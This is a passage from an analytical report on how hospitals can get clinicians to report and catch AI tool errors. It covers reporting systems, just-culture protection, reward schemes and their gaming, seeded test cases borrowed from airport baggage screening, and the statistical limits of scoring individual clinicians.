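An outside body can find patterns that no single hospital would see. If a scribe update causes one strange error in each of 50 hospitals, every hospital may dismiss its own as a fluke. But blinding the reports mainly protects the hospital. A nurse's name may still be on the internal form, and her manager may be the person who reads it.

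The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they believe regulation could stifle innovation. Voluntary reporting may also make hospitals more open about what went wrong. But hospitals with the most embarrassing faults have the least reason to take part, so the outside body may hear mostly from hospitals that already manage AI well.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. 24x7 reports that its standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Reporting is no longer a separate area, though monitoring may cover it. According to Digital Health Insights, assessors will probably look at evidence such as written policies and staff training.

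In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first in the country to earn the certificate. Its announcement describes its committees, training and monitoring but doesn't give the number of faults that staff reported or the network fixed. Certification publicly rewards a hospital's leaders for setting up a reporting process, but it gives them a reason to make staff use the process only if assessors ask to see the reports.

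Duke Health in North Carolina has the most detailed process, which Joyce, Economou and Silcox describe in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from March 2026. Staff use the ordinary safety form, which has a flag for AI. When someone ticks it, a clinician who knows about AI and the people responsible for that tool join the usual review. The reviewers record the cause, the severity and what they did about it, and refer serious cases to senior staff. Complaints that don't involve safety, such as that a tool is awkward to use, go into a separate register.

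This system is well designed to prevent losses at the sorting stage, and it adds only one tick to the reporter's work. It helps less with the two earlier steps, because a clinician must still notice the error, recognise that AI was involved and decide to file a report. Joyce and colleagues don't list a reply to the reporter among Duke's steps. They also give no results, and Duke was still introducing the flag in March, according to Healthcare Innovation. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals also consider thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which would be quicker than any form but would not record what was wrong.

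The VA is further behind. Its patient safety centre asked in 2025 for an AI category in the reporting system, but the VA shares that system with the Department of Defense, and nobody had made a formal decision. After the inspectors raised the matter, the centre planned to add the category and teach staff to report AI errors, with a target date of April 2027.

### Blame and protection

A physician risks little by reporting a false diabetes diagnosis in an AI-written note before she signs it, because the report shows that she checked the note. If she discovers the error a month later, reporting it means admitting that she signed a false record, which many hospitals' policies treat as a violation. Hospitals learn the most about how well their checks work from the faults that clinicians miss in review, but those are also the riskiest faults for clinicians to report.

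A just culture policy is meant to solve this problem. The hospital treats honest error as a chance to learn and disciplines staff only for reckless conduct. For example, a physician who read the draft and overlooked one word made an honest error, while one who signed hundreds of notes unopened after repeated warnings was reckless.

Most cases will fall in between. Suppose a physician skims her notes and misses a false diagnosis because she has 25 patients and no time set aside for checking. Her manager should ask whether her colleagues also skim and, if they do, change the schedule. Punishing only the physician whose patient was harmed would teach the others to keep quiet. The manager should judge her the same way whether the false diagnosis led to an unnecessary drug or another doctor spotted it in time.

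The VA plans to train staff to report AI errors and to penalize inappropriate use of chat tools. Either may be sensible, but a nurse who has misused a chat tool and then finds a dangerous mistake needs to know whether she will be penalized if she reports it. If the VA doesn't tell her, she may well assume that she will be.

American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence. A hospital could promise similar protection to clinicians who promptly report an AI error they missed, except in cases of reckless conduct or deliberate harm. The promise would work best if it explicitly named the AI policy, since staff may not trust a general statement about learning from mistakes.

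The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives staff some protection. It bars healthcare providers from punishing an employee for a good-faith report intended for a Patient Safety Organization, and it generally keeps such reports out of lawsuits. But a patient's lawyer can still get the medical record, and a manager can still retaliate in ways that are hard to prove, such as by assigning the employee worse shifts.

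Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider "safe harbors or other liability protections" for sharing information about AI safety. Hospitals would probably share more if they were less afraid of being sued. However, a hospital that could escape liability for an injury by reporting it would have less reason to prevent the next one. Policymakers could avoid most of that problem by protecting the report but still letting the patient sue over the injury.

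### Rewards for good catches

Many hospitals give "good catch" awards to staff who spot an error before it harms a patient, and some teaching hospitals have paid trainee doctors for filing safety reports. Similar rewards for reporting AI faults would have an advantage over the bonuses for agreement, speed or signatures discussed in earlier sections, because clinicians could earn them only by finding something wrong.

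The earlier model of checking weighed the cost of a check (*c*) against the tool's error rate (*e*), the chance of catching an error (*d*) and the clinician's loss from a missed one (*L*). Suppose she also receives an award worth *r* for each error she reports, and reporting takes effort worth *k*. If *r* is greater than *k*, checking is worth her while when

*ed*(*L* + *r* − *k*) > *c*

In the earlier example of a tool with a 2% error rate, a check took the clinician 2 units of effort and was worth only 1.2 to her. If she receives an award of 80 for reporting an error, and reporting takes 5 units of effort, the value of a check rises to 2.1, just enough to make checking worthwhile. A certificate and a mention in the newsletter will rarely be worth 80 to her, but they may be enough to get her to report an error she has already found.

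Under the same condition, a long reporting form can remove her reason to check. If reporting takes effort worth 15 instead of 5, a check is worth slightly less than 2, and she stops checking again. Shortening the form would be cheaper for the hospital than raising the award.

Staff who are paid for every report can find more to report without finding anything important. Of the 390 comments in San Francisco, 61 concerned wording or how the note referred to patients, and 34 concerned formatting. Some of these matter, such as when the scribe gets a patient's name wrong, but a physician paid for each report could report an awkward sentence in almost every draft.

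Extra reports can cause reviewers to miss useful ones. Suppose a hospital receives 20 reports a week, of which 10 are useful, and its reviewers have time to read all 20. It then introduces a bonus for reporting, and the total rises to 60, of which 15 are useful. If the reviewers pick 20 at random, they will read an average of 5 useful reports, half as many as before. The hospital could avoid this by rewarding only reports that a reviewer confirms, or by paying for more reviewers.

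The number of reports is an even worse guide to how much harm the hospital has prevented. Suppose an AI scribe makes 400 serious errors a month and staff report 20 of them. The vendor fixes the main cause, errors fall to 200, and staff report 10. Patients are safer, but a manager with a target of 20 reports a month has missed the target. Reports can also rise because the tool has got worse, more people are using it, or staff have become more willing to speak up. Duke's dashboards use normalised counts to adjust for changes in how many people use the tool.

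To distinguish the others, a hospital needs to estimate how many errors went unreported. It could ask physicians to rate a small random sample of notes each month, as UC Davis did in its pilot. If the sample suggests 400 serious errors both before and after an award begins, and reports rise from 20 to 40, staff have become more willing to report. Only a fall in the estimated 400 errors, or in the number left in signed notes, would suggest that patients had benefited.

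Physicians' corrections to AI drafts could serve as fault reports without any reward. The UC Davis vendor recorded how much of each draft physicians changed, and the median was 9% of the words. That percentage is too crude to reveal faults, because rewriting a clumsy paragraph changes more words than deleting a false diagnosis. But software could look for deleted diagnoses, drugs and doses, and send a sample to a reviewer. The physician would only have to correct the note, as she does now. She might object if the hospital also used her corrections to judge her, so the hospital would have to decide whether to do that before collecting them.

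### Suggestions from staff

Staff often know both what is wrong with a tool and how to improve it. At the VA, two employees built an application where colleagues could share the instructions, or prompts, they gave the chat tools. The inspectors found 135 prompts in it, including 79 clinical ones, of which 56 were for writing notes. The application was on a discussion site for one of the tools, and the site had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days.

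Many VA staff took part in this discussion, yet the safety system contained no mention of AI. The inspectors didn't say how many posts described faults, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the Swiss physicians also preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems with electronic records rather than use formal channels. A hospital could have someone read its discussion site and file reports for staff, who wouldn't have to change their habits.

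The prompt library offered no financial reward, but colleagues could thank contributors, and the site recorded 1,933 reactions in the same 90 days. However, popularity is a poor test of safety. A prompt that produces short, tidy notes will please busy physicians even if it sometimes leaves out an allergy, and the people who recommend it may not have noticed the omission.

The VA did not centrally check the prompts or their output. The inspectors argued that systematically refining and testing prompts could reduce errors, but they didn't measure whether any shared prompt improved or worsened notes. A hospital that wants to reward suggestions could test the most popular prompts on recorded visits with known contents, adopt those that reduce errors, and credit their writers. It should also thank employees whose prompts fail the test, since colleagues may already be using them.

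## What should a hospital reward, and how can it measure that?

A hospital that wants clinicians to check AI output carefully should reward them for catching errors. The hospital rarely knows how many errors there were to catch, so the most direct measure is to plant some and count how many of them the staff find. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least twenty years. The method can measure how well a team checks, but it takes too many cases to measure one person well enough to set their pay. Hospitals can also change how the work is done, for example by asking clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, though the evidence for such changes is mixed.

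### Seven things to reward

| Reward for | How the hospital measures it | How staff can game it | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tool | Counts log-ins or AI-drafted notes | Open the tool and ignore it | None |
| Advice agreement | Compares decisions with the AI's output | Accept everything | Discourages it |
| Completed review steps | Counts signatures and ticked boxes | Click without reading | Little |
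| Time spent reviewing | Records how long the output stays open | Leave it open while doing something else | Encourages it slightly |
| Correct overrides | Finds out the right answer for each override | Override at the slightest doubt | Encourages it, along with needless overrides |
| Errors caught in seeded test cases | Compares responses with known answers | Learn to recognise the tests, or flag everything | Encourages it |
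| Patient outcomes | Counts deaths, readmissions or missed diagnoses | Avoid sicker patients | Barely affects it |

Rewarding agreement with the AI is a bad idea, as the example of clinicians A and B showed, but agreement is still worth recording. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that detects when a radiologist and an AI tool disagree, according to ACR's *AI Powered Learning for Smarter Radiology Education*. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) suggest that hospitals use the agreement rate to look for over-reliance and complacency. Their team includes eye specialists at Moorfields and University College London and flight safety experts from Lufthansa.

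They don't say how much agreement is too much, but a hospital can calculate the minimum share of cases in which clinicians accepted wrong output. If a tool is right in a share *A* of cases and clinicians agree with it in a share *G*, that minimum is *G* − *A*. For example, if the tool is right 95% of the time and clinicians agree with it 99% of the time, they accepted at least four errors per 100 cases. The hospital needs to know the tool's accuracy on its own patients for this calculation.

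Agreement is also hard to define when the AI recommends a quantity. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that clinicians often moved their plan towards the AI's without adopting it. If a physician plans to give one litre of fluid, sees a recommendation of two and gives one and a half, the computer records a disagreement even though the AI changed her treatment. For an AI scribe, the closest equivalent to agreement is the share of the draft that the physician edits, which Taylor and colleagues obtained from the vendor. Physicians might leave mistakes in if they earned a bonus for editing less, or reword good sentences if they earned one for editing more.

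Before a hospital rewards completed reviews, it needs to define what a review is. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance documents on AI scribes, found that the documents rely on clinicians' verification as the main safeguard but define it differently. "Compare every dose with the prescription" is a better instruction than "verify the note" because an auditor can later check whether the doses match.

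Review time depends heavily on the case. In the British eye-tracking study of mammograms described earlier, readers took 34 seconds when the AI marked four or more spots and 25 seconds when it marked none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at cancers the AI had missed. Total reading time could therefore seem adequate even if readers neglected areas the AI had not marked.

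Paying for correct overrides sounds fair, since it rewards clinicians for being right when the AI is wrong. Suppose a clinician earns *R* for each correct override and loses *Q* for each mistaken one. If she thinks the AI is wrong with probability *p*, she gains by overriding whenever

*p* > *Q*/(*R* + *Q*)

With no penalty for mistakes, the right-hand side is zero, so she gains from any override that has a chance of being correct. A penalty equal to the reward raises the threshold to 50%, but it also makes her afraid to override, a fear KHI's template tries to prevent. She also loses money when the tool improves. If the vendor reduces its errors from ten per 100 cases to two, she can earn at most two rewards instead of ten.

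Patient outcomes matter most, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from them about how carefully one clinician checks AI output. Suppose AI errors would harm two of a physician's 1,000 patients each year, and careful checking would prevent one of these harms. Nobody could distinguish her from a careless colleague by counting harmed patients. ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that studies patient safety, recommends judging AI tools by their outcomes and cost, according to AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis*. Outcome data are more useful for judging a tool than a clinician, because the hospital can combine the results of everyone who uses the tool.

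### How seeded test cases work

A seeded test case contains a known AI error, and the hospital places it among real work to see whether the clinician catches the error. Planting 20 errors is easier than finding 20 by auditing output that clinicians have already signed. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, an auditor has to recheck about 1,000 outputs to find that many.

For software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the procedure could run as follows:

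1. Staff collect old mammograms with known answers, such as ones from women whose biopsies later confirmed cancer.
2. They attach wrong AI output to some of the images, for instance by removing the mark from a tumour. Ideally they copy mistakes that the tool has really made. On other images they leave the AI's correct output in place.
3. The software gives each case a fictitious name and record number, and blocks it from official reports.
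4. It adds the cases to the radiologists' queue at random, at a rate of perhaps one in 100.
5. The radiologist reads the case as usual, and the software records whether she followed the AI.
6. When she tries to file her report, the software tells her that the case was a test, shows her the right answer and removes the case.
7. The hospital combines the results for the department.

The test cases have to be rare. Researchers can include many errors in a laboratory test, and the 60 mammograms in the eye-tracking study included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But radiologists who saw that many mistakes in their daily work would soon stop trusting the tool.

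Without the cases in which the AI's output is correct, a radiologist could get a perfect score simply by overruling the AI every time.

No hospital seems to have published results from planting wrong AI output in live work, so the evidence comes from airports, laboratory experiments, and a study that planted cancers rather than AI errors.

### What airports have learned

Airport software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

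Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones, so a hospital should expect seeded cases to overstate how well its staff perform on real ones.

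The airport's tests also became less informative. Average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or had seen the same images before. As more people approached a perfect score, it took twice as many tests to tell them apart. Some images also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners noticed weapons in places where no terrorist would put them because they would be too easy to find. Similarly, a hospital that planted a tenfold overdose in every test would not learn whether its physicians notice less obvious errors.

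Screeners can raise their scores by flagging more bags, which catches more test images without making them any better at recognising a bomb. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that individual cabin-baggage screeners flagged between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags. For checked luggage, where screeners never see the passenger, airports can count false alarms properly by adding images of whole harmless bags.

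Test images may also make people better at the task, but the evidence conflicts. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search computer displays for rare letters. People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, and extra test displays reduced this problem in all four experiments. In the last one, students found 78.9% of the letters like those in most of the tests, up from 70.5% without tests. For letters that appeared in only a fifth of the tests, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could be due to chance. A hospital that planted only invented diagnoses might therefore do little to help physicians notice missing allergies, even though omissions were the most common errors in the scribe drafts at MedStar.

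Chen and Howe (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared volunteers who worked in pairs, as radiologists do in Australian breast screening, with volunteers who worked alone and saw many extra test images. The volunteers who saw test images found more targets but raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from images without one. In one experiment they took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds for the pairs. But the test images raised the share of images with a target to 44%, so a hospital that planted one case in 100 would probably see much smaller effects.

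### Tests in radiology and pathology

The closest clinical precedent is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. The images had fictitious names and histories, and software identified a case as a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case.

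The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by every reader in the laboratory. The radiologists could evidently see many of these cancers but missed them in routine work, where cancer is rare. An announced test, like the quiz at the end of a training course, would have made them look much more careful than they were. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use the method for regular audits, though creating the fictitious records had been laborious.

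A test of individual clinicians can fail competent people if they are given harder cases than others. In 2005 the US federal government began nationwide testing of everyone who examines cervical smears, using sets of ten slides. Examinees knew they were taking a test, and anyone who missed a single slide with a serious abnormality failed. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) objected in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* that the slides differed in difficulty. In a workshop, 67% of participants correctly classified one slide with a mild abnormality, while 94% correctly classified another that supposedly had the same diagnosis.

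Birdsong and colleagues wrote on behalf of the professions that had to take the test, so they had an interest in softening it. But they made a good practical argument for testing whole laboratories. Someone who is unsure about a slide will normally ask a colleague, and a test taken alone does not measure whether she does.

### Why twenty cases are too few

Suppose a clinician catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, a score of 70%. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for her true rate. If *s* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

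[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 out of 20, this runs from about 48% to 85%. She may miss half of the errors or only one in seven.

Suppose the hospital pays a bonus to everyone who catches at least 16 of 20. A clinician whose true rate is 70% will get the bonus 24% of the time by luck, while one whose true rate is 80%, the standard the hospital wants, will miss it 37% of the time. Clinicians who miss the bonus this way will rightly think the scheme unfair.

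Collecting enough test cases to score one clinician reliably takes years. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that took an average of 214 tests per airport screener. If a clinician reviewed 100 AI outputs a week and one of them was a test, collecting 214 tests would take just over four years. Hospitals might need more or fewer cases than the airport did, depending on how much their clinicians differ, but 20 would almost certainly not be enough.

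A team's result is much more precise than an individual's. If 20 clinicians each see 20 cases and together catch 280 of the 400 errors, the interval is 65% to 74%. The hospital should give them different cases, though. If everyone sees the same 20, the result describes those 20 errors well but may not apply to the tool's other errors.

A drawback of a team reward is that each person has little influence on it. A clinician who raises her rate from 60% to 80% adds one percentage point to the score of a team of 20. The reward may work better on the department head, who can change the schedule or the screen layout for everyone. Clinicians can still learn from seeing their own mistakes in private, even when their individual scores are too uncertain to base pay on.

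### Judging first

Experiments do not clearly show that clinicians follow fewer of an AI's mistakes when they record their own judgement before they see its output.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read mammograms with an AI whose recommendations were wrong in 30% of cases. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed wrong advice 36.1% of the time. When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct reading to the AI's wrong one 33.9% of the time. The difference is four cases out of 180 and could easily be due to chance. The researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may require radiologists to read unaided first and document their impression.

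In the same study, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. The radiologists read the same mammograms in three rounds and always saw the heatmaps in the last one, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, also found no significant difference between the two orders. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians with only conventional resources. The trial compared overall scores, so one order could still be safer when the AI is wrong.

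Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer corrected it only 35% to 47% of the time, though the AI was presumably wrong in some of those cases too. Physicians who used the AI from the start did about as well as those who made their own diagnosis first, and some did better.

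The case for having clinicians record an answer before they see the AI's is stronger when the aim is to measure reliance. The hospital can then count how often a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often she does the opposite. An agreement rate doesn't separate the two. But if the hospital based her pay on these counts, she could enter a careless first answer and then correct it with the AI's help.

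A sample of visits is enough for this purpose. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends that physicians who use AI scribes dictate or write their own brief note for about one visit in 20, before they read the draft. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would do this about once a day. If the note took four minutes, she would spend much less time than the 20 minutes needed to give every draft an extra minute, and her note should also reveal omissions in the draft.

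### Prompts, time and practice without AI

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Some of their 199 online participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

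Later evidence suggests a prompt works better if it tells people where to look. The traffic-light ratings in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial helped physicians, although that trial tested warnings rather than reflection in general. Slowing people down seems to do little by itself. Becker and colleagues review earlier laboratory work in which people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

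If a nurse gets 60 alerts a shift, a ten-second prompt on each would take ten minutes. She would probably also learn to dismiss the prompt without reading it, since even the near-hard stop in Philadelphia lost some of its effect after three months. A hospital could limit both problems by showing the prompt only when the tool's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious.

In the checking model, protected review time makes checking less burdensome, and it is the natural remedy for productivity pay. No trial seems to have tested it with clinicians. Airport security is a distant parallel, because the European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image inspection. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

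Experiments with enforced delays suggest that extra time alone does not make people search well. But it may help physicians who skim because the next patient is waiting more than it helps students who have nothing else to do. A hospital could test this by giving physicians in some departments 20 protected minutes a day, which would mean about one fewer visit each, and comparing how many seeded errors each department catches.

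Practice without AI is meant to preserve clinicians' skills. Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of unaided work, quotas of cases done without AI to provide a baseline, and "surprise breaks" from the software. They borrow these ideas from aviation. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when the workload is low or the weather is good, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

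These are proposals in an opinion article, and nobody seems to have tested them in a hospital. The fall in adenoma detection at the four Polish centres is a reason to take them seriously, but it does not show that a quota would prevent such a fall. Unaided practice can also lead doctors to miss adenomas. If detection software raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma by 14.4 percentage points, as in the earlier trial, then switching it off for 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies would mean that doctors find adenomas in about seven fewer patients.

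Doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies instead. Radiologists can practise more easily, by reading a scan unaided and then turning on the AI before they report, so the patient still benefits from the software. This practice might be the best reason to judge first, since the order seems to have little effect on over-reliance.

### Surveillance, safety and lost time

Clinicians may reasonably object that seeded cases are a form of surveillance. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues all gave written consent, and each saw only about eight test cases, too few to judge anyone. A permanent programme would be more intrusive. Even if a hospital promised to use individual scores only for learning, a later manager could use them to dismiss someone, or a patient's lawyer could ask for them.

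The hospital can answer most of this objection by telling staff about the tests in advance, reporting only team results to managers, and deleting individual scores after the clinician has seen them. This loses little, because individual scores are too imprecise to use for pay. Clinicians may also mind the tests less than one would expect. Research cited by Becker and colleagues found that baggage screeners considered their work more engaging with test images.

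The danger that test cases pose to patients depends on the type of tool. A test mammogram with a fictitious name harms nobody as long as the software removes it before anyone acts on the report. A false sepsis alert about a real patient could harm patients, because a nurse might leave another patient to respond to it, and a physician might order antibiotics. Hospitals should test responses to alerts in simulations, not on the ward.

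Scribe drafts are also awkward to test with planted errors, because a physician knows whom she has just seen and would spot a fictitious visit immediately. The hospital would have to insert an error into a real patient's draft and rely on software to remove it before the note entered the record. If the software failed, the hospital would have falsified the record. Recorded or acted visits, like those at MedStar, are safer, though physicians would know they were being tested.

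Airports have two precautions worth copying. After a test image appears, the screener must inspect the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. A physician who caught a planted error in a draft would likewise need to read the rest. Airports also still send people through with real prohibited items, partly because screeners who see threats only in test images may assume a bag is safe once the computer shows that no test image was used.

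Extra checks can also use up the time the tool was meant to save. If an AI scribe saves a physician one minute per note, and writing her own version takes four minutes, then doing so for a share *q* of her patients leaves an average saving of 1 − 4*q* minutes per note. She keeps 80% of the benefit if she does this for one patient in 20, and none of it if she does it for one in four. Tools that find more disease can justify more checking than tools that only save time, because the patient still gains even if the doctor works no faster.
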